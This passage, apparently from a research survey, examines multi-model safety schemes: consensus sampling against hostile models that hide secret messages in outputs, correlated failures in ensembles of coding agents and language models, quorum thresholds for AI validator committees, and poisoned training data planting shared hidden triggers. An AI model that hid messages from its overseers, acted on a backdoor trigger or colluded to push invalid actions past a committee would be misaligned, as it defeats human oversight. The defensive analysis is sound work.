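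One trustworthy model is therefore enough to keep unsafe outputs rare, but not to get a useful answer, since a single hostile model can block every safe output. More rounds don't help, because at R = 1,000 the system with s = 1 abstains only 37% of the time and gives an unsafe output the other 63%.

The guarantee covers the chance per request that the system releases an unsafe output. A caller who receives an output also needs to know how likely that output is to be unsafe. With s = 1, the system releases an unsafe output on only 0.4% of requests, but every output it releases is unsafe. With s = 2, the two probabilities are close because the system seldom abstains, and about 0.22% of the outputs it releases are unsafe.

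Setting s too high is dangerous. If Model 2 is also compromised and always returns u, the system with s = 2 releases u 94% of the time. k−s therefore has the same role as the fault bound f, and the number of models sharing a hidden trigger could exceed it.

### Why safe models have to overlap

Kalai and colleagues can limit how often their method abstains only if more than half the models are safe, which a vote on outputs also requires. Otherwise, hostile models can supply all of the s lowest probabilities and set them to zero.

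With three models and one hostile, the hostile model can supply only one of the two lowest. The other is at least as high as the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities. The average of the lowest two is therefore at least half that minimum. Added up over all outputs, this means that each round succeeds with probability at least half the safe models' overlap. For s safe models in general, the chance of abstaining is at most

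(1 − overlap/s)ᴿ,

where the overlap is that of the k−s+1 safe models that have most in common. In the example, Models 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.5 + 0.399 + 0.001 = 0.9, so the limit is 0.55⁴, or 9.2%. The actual figure was 9.1%.

If the overlap were only 0.2, getting abstention below 1% could take 44 rounds, and the guaranteed limit on risk would rise to 44 times the safe models' own risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for given models, any rule that abstains less often offers weaker protection in the worst case.

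### Which harms the guarantee suits

Multiplying a risk by R is acceptable only if the risk is already tiny. Kalai (2025), in a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, says that current models may have a 5% chance of complying with a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around their safety training. Ten times 5% is 50%, so the guarantee is of little use there. But a trustworthy model would almost never write a particular secret message by accident, so that risk would still be very small when multiplied by ten.

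Kalai and colleagues also limit how much information secret messages can leak. Whatever the hostile models do, they can only affect which of R outputs drawn from the safe models is returned, or whether the system abstains. These R+1 possibilities can carry at most log₂(R+1) bits, which is 2.3 bits per reply when R = 4. A 20-digit card number takes 67 bits, so one reply can't carry it, but the limit alone wouldn't stop a model from leaking it over 29 replies. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) points out a similar gap in the copyright guarantee, which covers a single prompt but not many prompts together.

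Requiring agreement is also a poor safeguard against ordinary mistakes, because trustworthy models can share them. If every model gives the same wrong dose for a medicine, the system will release it. *Unanimously Wrong* tests a different way to abstain in such cases, using medical questions on which eight samples from one model initially agree. Its method, ProbeGuard, searches for evidence against the shared answer and asks the model the question eight more times with that evidence included. Answers changed 14% to 26.5% of the time when the original was wrong, and 3.3% to 5.5% when it was right. ProbeGuard also measures whether the eight original explanations support one another. It combines the two measures into a score and uses questions with known answers to set the minimum score for replying.

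On the standard test where 13.4% of unanimous answers were wrong, this lowered the error rate to 9.0% and removed nearly two thirds of the errors, but the system answered only 55% of the unanimous questions. The limit on errors also holds only if new questions resemble those used to set the threshold.

### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling twice. In the first test, each output was a 64-bit string. One safe source produced ones and zeros equally often, and another produced ones 52% of the time. A hostile source hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits at certain positions. The researchers ran 20,000 trials for each combination of secret length and number of rounds (one to five).

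As predicted, the method suppressed longer secrets more strongly and abstained less often with more rounds. For a 16-bit secret, the formulas imply that abstention falls from about 56% with one round to 6% with five. The method can't suppress a one-bit secret, because safe strings contain it half the time by chance. Even 20,000 trials are few for testing a rare harm. A random string contains a given 16-bit secret about once in 65,536 times, so the guarantee for five rounds allows only one or two unsafe outputs in that many trials.

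The second test used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images. Two sources generated ordinary pictures, and a third generated pictures that looked normal but hid a 20-digit number. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the doctored pictures. A plain mixture of the three sources would release a doctored picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 released none over 30 prompts. It abstained on 11 prompts with one round, 7 with two rounds, 3 with three rounds and 0 with four.

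The test produced no unsafe pictures in 30 attempts, but the true rate could still be as high as 12%. The lack of abstentions at four rounds was also partly luck. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so their overlap was 1, and the theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25% for one to four rounds. Using the same model twice also meant that the test didn't cover the method's main practical problem, that separately trained models may hardly overlap.

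### Overlap in longer outputs

Small differences between models can add up as an output gets longer. The two safe sources in the bit experiment differ by only two percentage points per bit, and their overlap is about 87% for strings of 64 bits. It would be 11% for 6,400 bits and less than one in a million for 64,000. Overlap need not fall this fast for text. Kalai and colleagues note that a good model tends to continue whatever punctuation style a text already uses, so a difference in punctuation habits may matter only once. They still expect very low overlap between current models on long answers, and correct answers that differ only in wording reduce it further. Agreement is easier to reach on yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and short factual answers.

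One suggested remedy is to let a small, trusted model write the final output. Large models would supply short hints and then judge whether the result is acceptable. Another is to multiply every release probability by 2ᴸ, capped at 1. This makes abstention much rarer but also multiplies the limit on risk by 2ᴸ.

A system can also combine models one token at a time. For each possible next token, it takes the lowest probability that any of the models gives, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1 and picks a token. The system then hardly ever needs to abstain, but each rescaling can raise the risk. Vyas and colleagues measured this for two models with 350 million parameters, trained on separate halves of a collection of web text. The limit on risk grew by an average of 0.228 bits per token, a factor of about 1.17, which compounds to about seven million over 100 tokens. This hardly matters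 for copyright, because by their estimate a model that has never seen a 100-token passage would produce it with a probability of around 2⁻³²². But for a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the safe models, the limit would be useless because it would exceed 1.

*Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) presents a later method that keeps the text so far about equally likely under both models, which prevents a long run of tokens that are likely under only one of them. It reproduced substantially less memorised text than the method of Vyas and colleagues.

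Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, raise the overlap by starting every model from the same base. They train one copy on each of several datasets collected for the same task. They expect every dataset to teach the wanted skill, but the unwanted side effects to differ from one dataset to another. Suppose a word has a probability of 1% in the base model, and training on one dataset raises it to 41% while training on another leaves it unchanged. Averaging the two copies would give the word 21%, while taking the minimum gives it 1% before rescaling.

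In one test, both copies of the base model learned to end their answers with a joke. Each copy also learned from lists of numbers written by another model. One copy's lists came from a model with a hidden preference for pandas, and the other's came from a model that preferred eagles. Numbers alone can pass such preferences from one model to another. The combined model kept the jokes and suppressed the preferences. Narang and colleagues then trained a new model on the combined outputs, so only one model has to run. This saves computation, but the new model has no guarantee for each output. A flaw in the base model would also survive, because every copy starts with it.

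### Reliable Consensus Sampling

In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) object that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful. Their variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, first released in December 2025, always returns an output. It runs the same R rounds but saves every rejected output. If all rounds fail, it shortlists the s saved outputs that had the highest chance of release. For each of these, it adds up the k−s highest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the output with the largest total.

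This last step ignores low probabilities, so hostile models can't veto safe outputs. But k−s is also the number of models that may be hostile, so those models can supply every number in the final comparison. In the example with three models, the shortlist has two places. After four rejections, there is a 49% chance that at least three of the four saved outputs are u, which puts u on the shortlist. It then wins, because Model 3 gives it a probability of 1, while the highest that any model gives a is 0.6. The overall chance of an unsafe output rises from 0.2% to about 4.6%, more than ten times the limit that consensus sampling guarantees.

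Cui and colleagues claim a limit on risk equal to the original limit plus a second term. That term is (1−Z)ᴿ times the chance that the forced choice is unsafe, where R is the number of rounds and Z is the chance that one round releases something. They call it negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. But (1−Z)ᴿ is also the rate at which ordinary consensus sampling abstains, which was more than 70% in their own experiments. The term is negligible only when forced choices are very rare, and in that case ordinary consensus sampling would rarely have abstained anyway.

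The experiments simulated hostile models by altering the output probabilities of real ones. The main measure was how often the final output came from a safe model. Subtracting this and the abstentions from 100% gives the share that came from unsafe models:

| Hostile models | Consensus sampling: safe source | Consensus sampling: unsafe source | Consensus sampling: abstained | Reliable version: safe source | Reliable version: unsafe source |
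|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Colluding | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

When a minority of models is hostile, the new version returns outputs from unsafe models more than twice as often as the old one, so a caller with a safe fallback would be worse off with it. A caller who must have an answer would be better off, because 83% of the outputs that the new version returned in that setting came from safe models, compared with 72% for the old. The difference was much larger when hostile models colluded. These figures don't measure harm directly, since an unsafe model can also return a harmless output, and consensus sampling is most likely to release an unsafe model's output when the safe models support it.

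Cui and colleagues add a way to learn from mistakes. When someone finds that a released output was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that output the highest probability and excludes that model from similar tasks. About 90% of the models identified this way were unsafe. This can help with harms that are discovered later, but a well-hidden message may never be found.

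## Do separately built models fail on different inputs?

The case for voting depends on models making different mistakes, and developers often hope that models trained separately by different companies will do so. The best-known test of a similar hope is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote the same program without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted.

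They then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 yes-or-no results differed from those of a well-tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed at once.

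Some of the faults show how people working separately can make the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Versions that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs, though. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Each of their versions failed at least 71 times as a result, but this fault made versions fail together on only eight inputs.

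Critics objected that the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson replied that the version by their most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the shared faults. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, suggests that the task may have been close to a worst case because many of its conditions hold if any one of several things is true. An error about one of those things stays hidden whenever another is true, so errors in different versions tend to surface on the same inputs. If two unrelated errors can surface only on the same 10% of inputs, they will surface together ten times as often as you would expect from their visible failure rates.

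Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one program. They also say that voting can still help, but is less reliable than the assumption of independence suggests.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Like Littlewood and Rushby's two complex safety channels, separately written programs can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, put this into mathematical form. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. Two versions by separate teams then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, one version fails with a probability equal to the mean of θ, and both fail with probability

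mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The probability that two separately built versions both fail on a random input is the square of the average failure probability plus the variance in failure probability across inputs. If their failures were independent, it would be only the square. Separate versions therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input is equally hard.

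Suppose each version fails half the time on a hard 1% of inputs and 0.1% of the time on the other 99%. One version then fails on 0.60% of inputs overall. A three-way vote fails when at least two versions fail. That still happens half the time on the hard inputs, but only about 3 times in a million on the rest, so the vote fails on 0.50% of inputs. If the versions' failures were independent across all inputs, it would fail on only 0.01%. Adding versions doesn't help here, and even a vote among 101 would fail on 0.50%. As in any majority vote, extra versions would help if each version failed on the hard inputs less than half the time, and would do harm if each failed more often than that.

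Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different development methods. If method A has difficulty θA and method B has difficulty θB, versions from the two methods both fail with probability

(mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose the three versions in the example come from three methods, each with its own 1% of hard inputs, and these sets don't overlap. Each version still fails on 0.60% of inputs, but the vote now fails on about 0.003%.

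Bishop describes a real case of negatively correlated failures in early versions of a reactor protection program written by teams in England, Norway and Finland. One version had a fault that could only produce a wrong 1, and another had a fault in the same function that could only produce a wrong 0, so the two faults could never make both versions fail on the same input.

### Coding agents in place of students

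*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Given the original specification, 23 models running in five agent systems each wrote one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 versions, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

On a million new random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Even among the 146 pairs of failing versions written in different languages, 81 pairs had both versions fail on exactly the same inputs.

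Most failures involved two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle can be far larger than the smallest circle containing the points, whose diameter is the longest side. Versions from several agent systems had this fault, but none of the 11 accepted versions from OpenAI's Codex system failed on any input.

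Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues simulated majority votes for all 17,296 trios of versions, and the mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for one version to 131 for three. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The benefit of voting was less even than the averages suggest. One version failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures, and any two sound versions can outvote it. Without that version, single versions would have averaged 173 failures. Voting removed the failures caused by faults that only one member had, but almost none of those caused by the shared fault. As a result, about 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single versions, but the remaining trios failed on 416 inputs on average, close to the maximum of 419.

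In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested many more tasks. They had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, and simulated votes among the rest. They then calculated the improvement from voting as a fraction of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. For example, suppose one program is right 80% of the time and a vote would be right 90% of the time if failures were independent. If the vote is actually right 84.3% of the time, the fraction is 0.43. Overall, the fraction was 0.43 for votes among three programs and 0.44 for five. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

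The calculation treats every test of a problem as equally hard, so some of the shortfall may come from tests that are hard for every program, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The effect on the vote is the same either way. Failures were even more closely linked on inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed, such as the largest permitted size.

Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how its values were arranged. Programs like these may fail on different inputs in a test suite but fail together on inputs outside it.

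### When models give the same wrong answer

When two models both answer a question wrong, their answers can match or differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often they match, using 71 models and about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices among the wrong options.

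Shared errors matter to a caller who trusts an answer because two models agree on it. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors are unrelated and the wrong options are equally likely, both models give the right answer on 64% of questions and the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so about 2% of their matching answers are wrong. Now suppose each model is still right on 80% of questions, but both are wrong on 12% and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. Both are then right on 72% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 7.2%, so about 9% of their matching answers are wrong.

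Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. The questions may explain some of this agreement. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so people would probably also converge on some of them. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will also tend to agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

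Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in programs, where the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The results don't directly contradict each other, because Nogueira and colleagues measured whether programs failed the same tests, while Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong answers matched. It is still unclear whether models generally fail more alike as they improve.

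Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether models agree even when a question has no correct answer. They gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. The measure corrects for a general preference for one letter, so the models must have reacted to the strings in similar ways. This suggests that models share habits as well as knowledge, but it doesn't show how many errors on real questions come from those habits.

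The same researchers also tried five ways of combining answers to yes-or-no questions, including majority votes and votes weighted by confidence. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer, even with 25 samples from each of five models. On 35 expert-level questions, accuracy was as low as 5.7%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

These tests are too small to rule out moderate gains. The five models were all open-weight and came from only three families, Gemma, GPT-oss and Qwen. On a test of 100 factual questions, voting raised the score of GPT-oss-20B from 74% to 80%, but the margin of error was about 8 points either way. The voting prompts also asked for only a yes or no, without reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about models that reason before answering.

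### What thirty correlated answers are worth

For numerical estimates, a short calculation shows how much shared error reduces the value of extra answers. Suppose each of N answers has error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of N² terms divided by N². N of these terms are the variances σ², and the other N(N−1) are covariances of ρσ², so the variance of the average is

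σ² × (1 + (N−1)ρ) / N.

The average of M independent answers has variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the *effective ensemble size*, the number of independent answers with the same variance:

M = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ).

N answers count as N independent answers when ρ is 0 and as one when ρ is 1. M stays below 1/ρ however large N is, so when ρ is 0.5, any number of answers will count as fewer than two independent ones.

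*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, November 2026) applies this formula to answers to *Fermi questions*, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the amount of coffee people drank at a conference. Fifteen open-weight models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions, with errors measured in powers of ten. The correlation between two answers from the same model was 0.906, which makes 30 answers worth 1.1 independent ones. The correlation between answers from different models was 0.59, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.7.

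Averaging 30 answers from a model reduced its typical error by a median of only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had scattered evenly around the true value. Repeated answers to the same question did vary independently, but around the model's own usual answer, which was often wrong by much more than the variation. Averaging removes the variation but not the error in the usual answer. When agents saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread within teams of five fell by 93%, but the error they shared hardly changed.

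The effective size can rise while the average becomes less accurate. Suppose the shared part of the error has variance 9 and the random part has variance 1. Then ρ is 0.9, and 30 answers are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. If someone adds noise that raises the random variance to 9, ρ falls to 0.5 and the 30 answers are equivalent to 1.9, but the error variance of the average rises from 9.03 to 9.3. The formula also measures only variance, so it misses any bias that is the same on every question. If 30 models all tend to overestimate tenfold, their average does too, even if their remaining errors are uncorrelated.

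The effective size also doesn't show how often a vote will be wrong. In the earlier example with 1% hard inputs, the correlation between two versions' failures is 0.41, so three versions have an effective size of 1.6. Voting among the three reduces failures only from 0.60% of inputs, the rate for one version, to 0.50%.

The Fermi study's models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning. Averaging helped more when random variation was larger. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, one model's error fell by 21.7%.

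### The limit on large votes

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how accurate a vote can become when errors are correlated. They consider true-or-false questions and models that are each right with probability α. Each question has a value U that is the same for all models, where a low U means a hard question. Each model also has its own random value ξ. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A model gives the wrong answer if

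√ρ × U + √(1−ρ) × ξ < Φ⁻¹(1−α).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The threshold on the right makes each model wrong with probability 1−α.

With very many models, the individual values ξ balance out, and whether the majority is right depends only on U. Exactly half the models are wrong when U equals Φ⁻¹(1−α)/√ρ, and more than half are wrong when U is lower. The majority of a very large ensemble is therefore wrong with probability

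Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α) / √ρ).

Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers can do better under these assumptions. For models that are each right 80% of the time, the limits are:

| ρ | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 6.2% |
| 0.55 | 12.8% |
| 0.9 | 18.8% |

This ρ is the correlation between the models' hidden scores, not between their errors, so it can't be used in the formula for effective size. The limit also assumes that all models are equally accurate and all pairs are equally correlated, which isn't true of real ensembles.

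Turkmen and colleagues estimated an average ρ of 0.55 for 12 models on medical questions. The estimate was about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and often 0.4 to 0.5 between families. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the average was 0.90.

They also used these dependencies to choose ensembles. If errors were independent, the best ensemble of a given size would contain the most accurate models. On the medical questions, their method left out some OpenAI models in favour of less accurate ones from other companies. Its lowest error rate was 16.3%, with five models, compared with 17.0% for choosing by accuracy alone. The most accurate single model was wrong about 17% of the time, so the gain was small. Another rule, which penalised similar answers more heavily, chose as its second member a model that was right only 66% of the time. The error rate of that rule's ensembles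 levelled off at about 17.3%.

### Which changes make failures more different

An operator can vary the randomness, the prompt, the programming language or the model. The studies measured these effects in different ways, but a change of model generally helped most. The figures from Nogueira and colleagues are the fractions of the possible gain that a three-way vote achieved without and with the variation:

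| What varies | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature (randomness) | Most common answer changed in 2.9% of cases (Denisov-Blanch and colleagues); team error changed by about 1% at most (Fortuna and Bertalanič) |
| Prompt | 0.41 → 0.44 (Nogueira and colleagues) |
| Programming language | 0.37 → 0.44 (Nogueira and colleagues) |
| Model | 0.27 → 0.44 (Nogueira and colleagues); error 6.6% below that of the models' separate teams (Fortuna and Bertalanič) |

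The choice of models also matters. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least overlap in their failures, and combining them achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. But no combination in that study or the Fermi study clearly beat the best single model.

The models in an ensemble normally all receive the same task description, so a gap in it can cause errors in all of them. Bishop reports an experiment with reactor software in which the specification caused 12 of 104 faults. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of which came from the specification. Testing had removed most of the programming faults but few of the specification faults, which different teams were likely to share.

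Later projects sent every correction of the specification to all teams and tested the versions more thoroughly. In one of them, an average trio failed about 13 times less often than a single version, compared with 4 times less often in an earlier NASA experiment. This suggests clarifying the task before adding more AI models. If two capable models interpret an instruction differently, it probably contains an ambiguity that could mislead others.

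Littlewood and Miller's model also predicts better results from components that have difficulty with different inputs. A system could pair a language model with a program that calculates the answer, or give one model documents that another lacks. Fortuna and Bertalanič describe retrieving facts for each question as promising, but they did not test it. Knight and Leveson recommend learning from hardware engineers, who look for ways components could fail together and change the design to prevent them.

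### How to show that an ensemble is diverse enough

Average results can't show that a particular ensemble is diverse enough. *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) points out that the models of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller describe a randomly chosen pair of versions, not a specific pair. Specific combinations can differ greatly from the average. In the NASA experiment, according to Bishop, at least 60% of trios of versions masked every failure, but about 10% reduced failures by a fifth or less.

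The most direct evidence is how often the models are wrong together on new, representative cases with known answers. When three models vote, the majority can be wrong only if at least two of them are, so its error rate can't exceed the sum of the rates at which each pair is wrong together. If the three pairs are wrong together on 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.2% of cases, the majority is wrong on at most 0.5%. The caller can also measure the majority's error rate directly. The ensemble is diverse enough for its purpose if that rate is below what the caller can tolerate, but it is worth using only if it also improves on the best single model.

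A test of independence doesn't show whether a vote will be accurate enough. The coding agents' programs clearly failed such a test, but most groups of three made no errors in a million cases. A vote among three weak models could be wrong too often even if their errors were independent.

Small samples can miss shared failures. In the example where a vote fails on 0.50% of inputs, a sample of 300 random cases would include no failed votes 22% of the time. Testers can find shared faults sooner by adding unusual and borderline cases, although the error rate on those cases won't match the rate in normal use. They should also examine the causes of failures, because different failure patterns can come from the same mistake.

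Testing can't establish extremely low failure rates, since showing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion cases without a failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments therefore can't justify assuming that failures are independent in systems that need such rates. Random tests are also little help against an attacker who searches for inputs that make several models fail together.

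## Can the number of faulty models be bounded in advance?

The classical thresholds assume that at most f replicas are faulty. Engineers can justify a value of f for crashes and hardware faults. For the mistakes of learned models, testing can usually support only a statistical estimate of how often the models fail together on one kind of task, and an attacker who chooses the inputs can make that estimate useless.

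### Faulty machines and difficult inputs

A server usually stays either faulty or working for a stretch of time. Suppose ten servers are each faulty 1% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that more than three are faulty at once is about 2 in a million, so f = 3 is a reasonable bound, whatever requests arrive.

Now suppose all ten servers run the same model, which gets 1% of inputs wrong. All ten copies fail on the same inputs, so the chance of more than three wrong answers is 1%, about 5,000 times higher than before. The number of wrong answers can also jump from zero to ten between one request and the next. The copies still protect against crashes and random memory errors, but not against this fault in their shared weights.

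An operator can replace a broken server, but restarting a model that gave a wrong answer reloads the same weights. Excluding the model may remove the only one that would answer the next input correctly. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes models that follow the rules but give wrong answers as "temporary" Byzantine agents, because another round of discussion may correct them.

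Attacks can also change the number of faulty models while a system runs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the standard Byzantine model assumes a fixed, known number of faulty agents, whereas a malicious prompt can spread from one agent to the next.

### The Honest Quorum Problem

Suppose an operator wants to give a cloud service account write access to a production system. Several AI validators examine the same request and evidence. Each replies on time, signs its vote and votes only once. Enough of them approve for the change to go ahead, even though it breaks a rule that keeps two parts of the system separate.

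He and Yu call this the *Honest Quorum Problem*. "Honest" means only that the validators follow the protocol, not that they judge the request correctly.

Counting votes can't by itself establish that an action is safe. The same validators could sign the same approvals in two situations, one where the action is safe and one where it is unsafe. A rule based only on the votes must make the same decision in both. Telling them apart requires a further assumption, such as a trusted checker, independent evidence, or a limit on how many validators will wrongly approve the same action.

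He and Yu develop the last option by adding two *budgets* to the usual bound of f Byzantine validators:

- **Shared wrong approvals (e).** This is the smallest number such that, with probability at least 1−δ, no more than e of the validators outside the Byzantine group approve an invalid action.
- **Unusable support (u).** This is the smallest number such that, with probability at least 1−ε, no more than u of the validators outside the Byzantine group fail to give a usable approval to a valid action. They may reject it, abstain, reply too late or describe it in a way that the system can't match with the other votes.

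The designer chooses the small probabilities δ and ε. If each is 5%, the probability that both limits hold is at least 90%, even if their failures are related.

The budgets are separate because several validators that wrongly approve the same action can push it through, while validators that reject good actions or never reply can halt the system. *Can AI Agents Agree?* reports that most failures in its experiments were timeouts and stalled discussions, not corrupted values.

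### Choosing the number of approvals

Suppose there are N validators and an action goes ahead after q approvals. Three conditions limit the choice of q.

An invalid action can collect up to f approvals from Byzantine validators and e from the others. To keep it from going ahead,

q > f + e.

With e = 0, this is the familiar rule of f+1 matching replies.

A valid action may get no approval from the f Byzantine validators, and another u may give no usable one. The remaining validators must be enough for it to go ahead, so

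q ≤ N − f − u.

The system must also avoid approving two conflicting actions, such as two different settings for the same account. Any two groups of q validators share at least 2q−N members. Only Byzantine validators would sign both actions, so the system is safe from conflicting decisions if the shared members outnumber them:

2q − N > f.

The budget e doesn't appear here, because a validator that follows the protocol may approve the wrong action but won't sign two conflicting ones.

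With N = 10, f = 1 and u = 2, progress requires q to be at most 10 − 1 − 2 = 7. Preventing conflicts requires 2q > 11, so q must be at least 6. Whether any threshold works then depends on e:

| Shared wrong approvals | Needed to stop invalid actions | Needed to prevent conflicts | Most that progress allows | Thresholds that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 or 7 |
| e = 7 | 9 | 6 | 7 | none |

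With e = 7, a threshold of 7 would let invalid actions through, and a threshold of 9 could block valid ones. The largest e that this committee can handle is 5, with q = 7.

Two more validators would solve the problem if e stayed at 7 and u at 2, because a committee of 12 could use q = 9. But if the new validators made the same mistakes as the old ones, e would rise to 9. The committee would then have to require 11 approvals to stop invalid actions, but could still require no more than 9 if it was to make progress. Extra validators help only if they add more usable approvals than shared mistakes.

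A designer could instead treat every mistaken validator as Byzantine and apply the classical 3f+1 rule to f+e faults. He and Yu show that this is safe but uses more validators than necessary. With f = 1 and e = 4, it requires 16 validators, while the separate conditions require only 10, or 9 with q = 6.

Copies of one model also set a minimum level of risk. If seven of ten validators are copies and the committee needs q = 7 approvals, the copies can approve an action on their own. When the model wrongly approves 1 in 200 invalid actions, the committee therefore approves at least 1 in 200, and adding more copies can't lower that rate. With f = 1, no model should supply more than five validators, because six copies and one Byzantine validator could reach seven approvals.

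### Estimating the budgets

The conditions are simple to apply once e and u are known, but those numbers have to come from tests. He and Yu propose running the committee on tasks with known correct verdicts and using cautious upper estimates of e and u. Their example uses invented figures for seven validators and f = 1. Seven copies of one model have e = 5 and u = 2, so safety requires seven approvals but progress allows only four. A committee drawn from three model families has e = 2 and u = 1, and only q = 5 meets both conditions. He and Yu report no measurements of e or u for real models.

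Testers have to count how many validators approve each invalid action, because the rate at which pairs of validators fail together doesn't determine how often all of them do. Suppose three validators are each wrong on 10% of tasks, and each pair is wrong together on 1%, as if their errors were independent. All three might be wrong together on 0.1% of tasks, as full independence would imply, or on 1%, if the third is wrong whenever the other two are. A rule that requires all three approvals would fail ten times as often in the second case.

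The estimates also apply only to the kind of task tested. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests would fool eight of ten validators, and every other request would fool at most four. For a randomly chosen request, e = 4 holds with 99.99% probability. But an attacker who finds one of the rare requests can submit it repeatedly, and the estimate doesn't predict how often that will happen. Protecting against such an attacker requires a limit that holds for every request the attacker could make.

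He and Yu suggest that an estimate should normally expire after 30 days, and immediately if a model, tool or document collection changes. Once it expires, the system would pass requests to a person or require approval from N−f validators until someone repeats the tests. These rules don't fully protect against a provider changing its model without telling anyone, so He and Yu also recommend running test cases continuously.

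### What can make many models fail at once

An input that misleads one model often misleads others. Maloyan found that attacks on AI judges transferred between open models up to 62.6% of the time. An attacker can therefore practise on a freely available model before trying a committee they can't inspect.

Poisoned training data can have a similar effect. If several developers train on the same corrupted documents, their models may learn the same *trigger*, an input that sets off hidden behaviour. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain it, so every model can look sound until the attacker uses the trigger.

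Searching for the trigger may not help much, because blocking the triggers that a search finds could leave the attacker's own trigger working. Maloyan examined data from a competition to find triggers planted in Pythia-1.4B, a small language model. The search found substitute triggers that set off the hidden behaviour about 99% of the time, but it scored only 0.17 at recovering the original triggers, compared with 0.14 for a baseline method.

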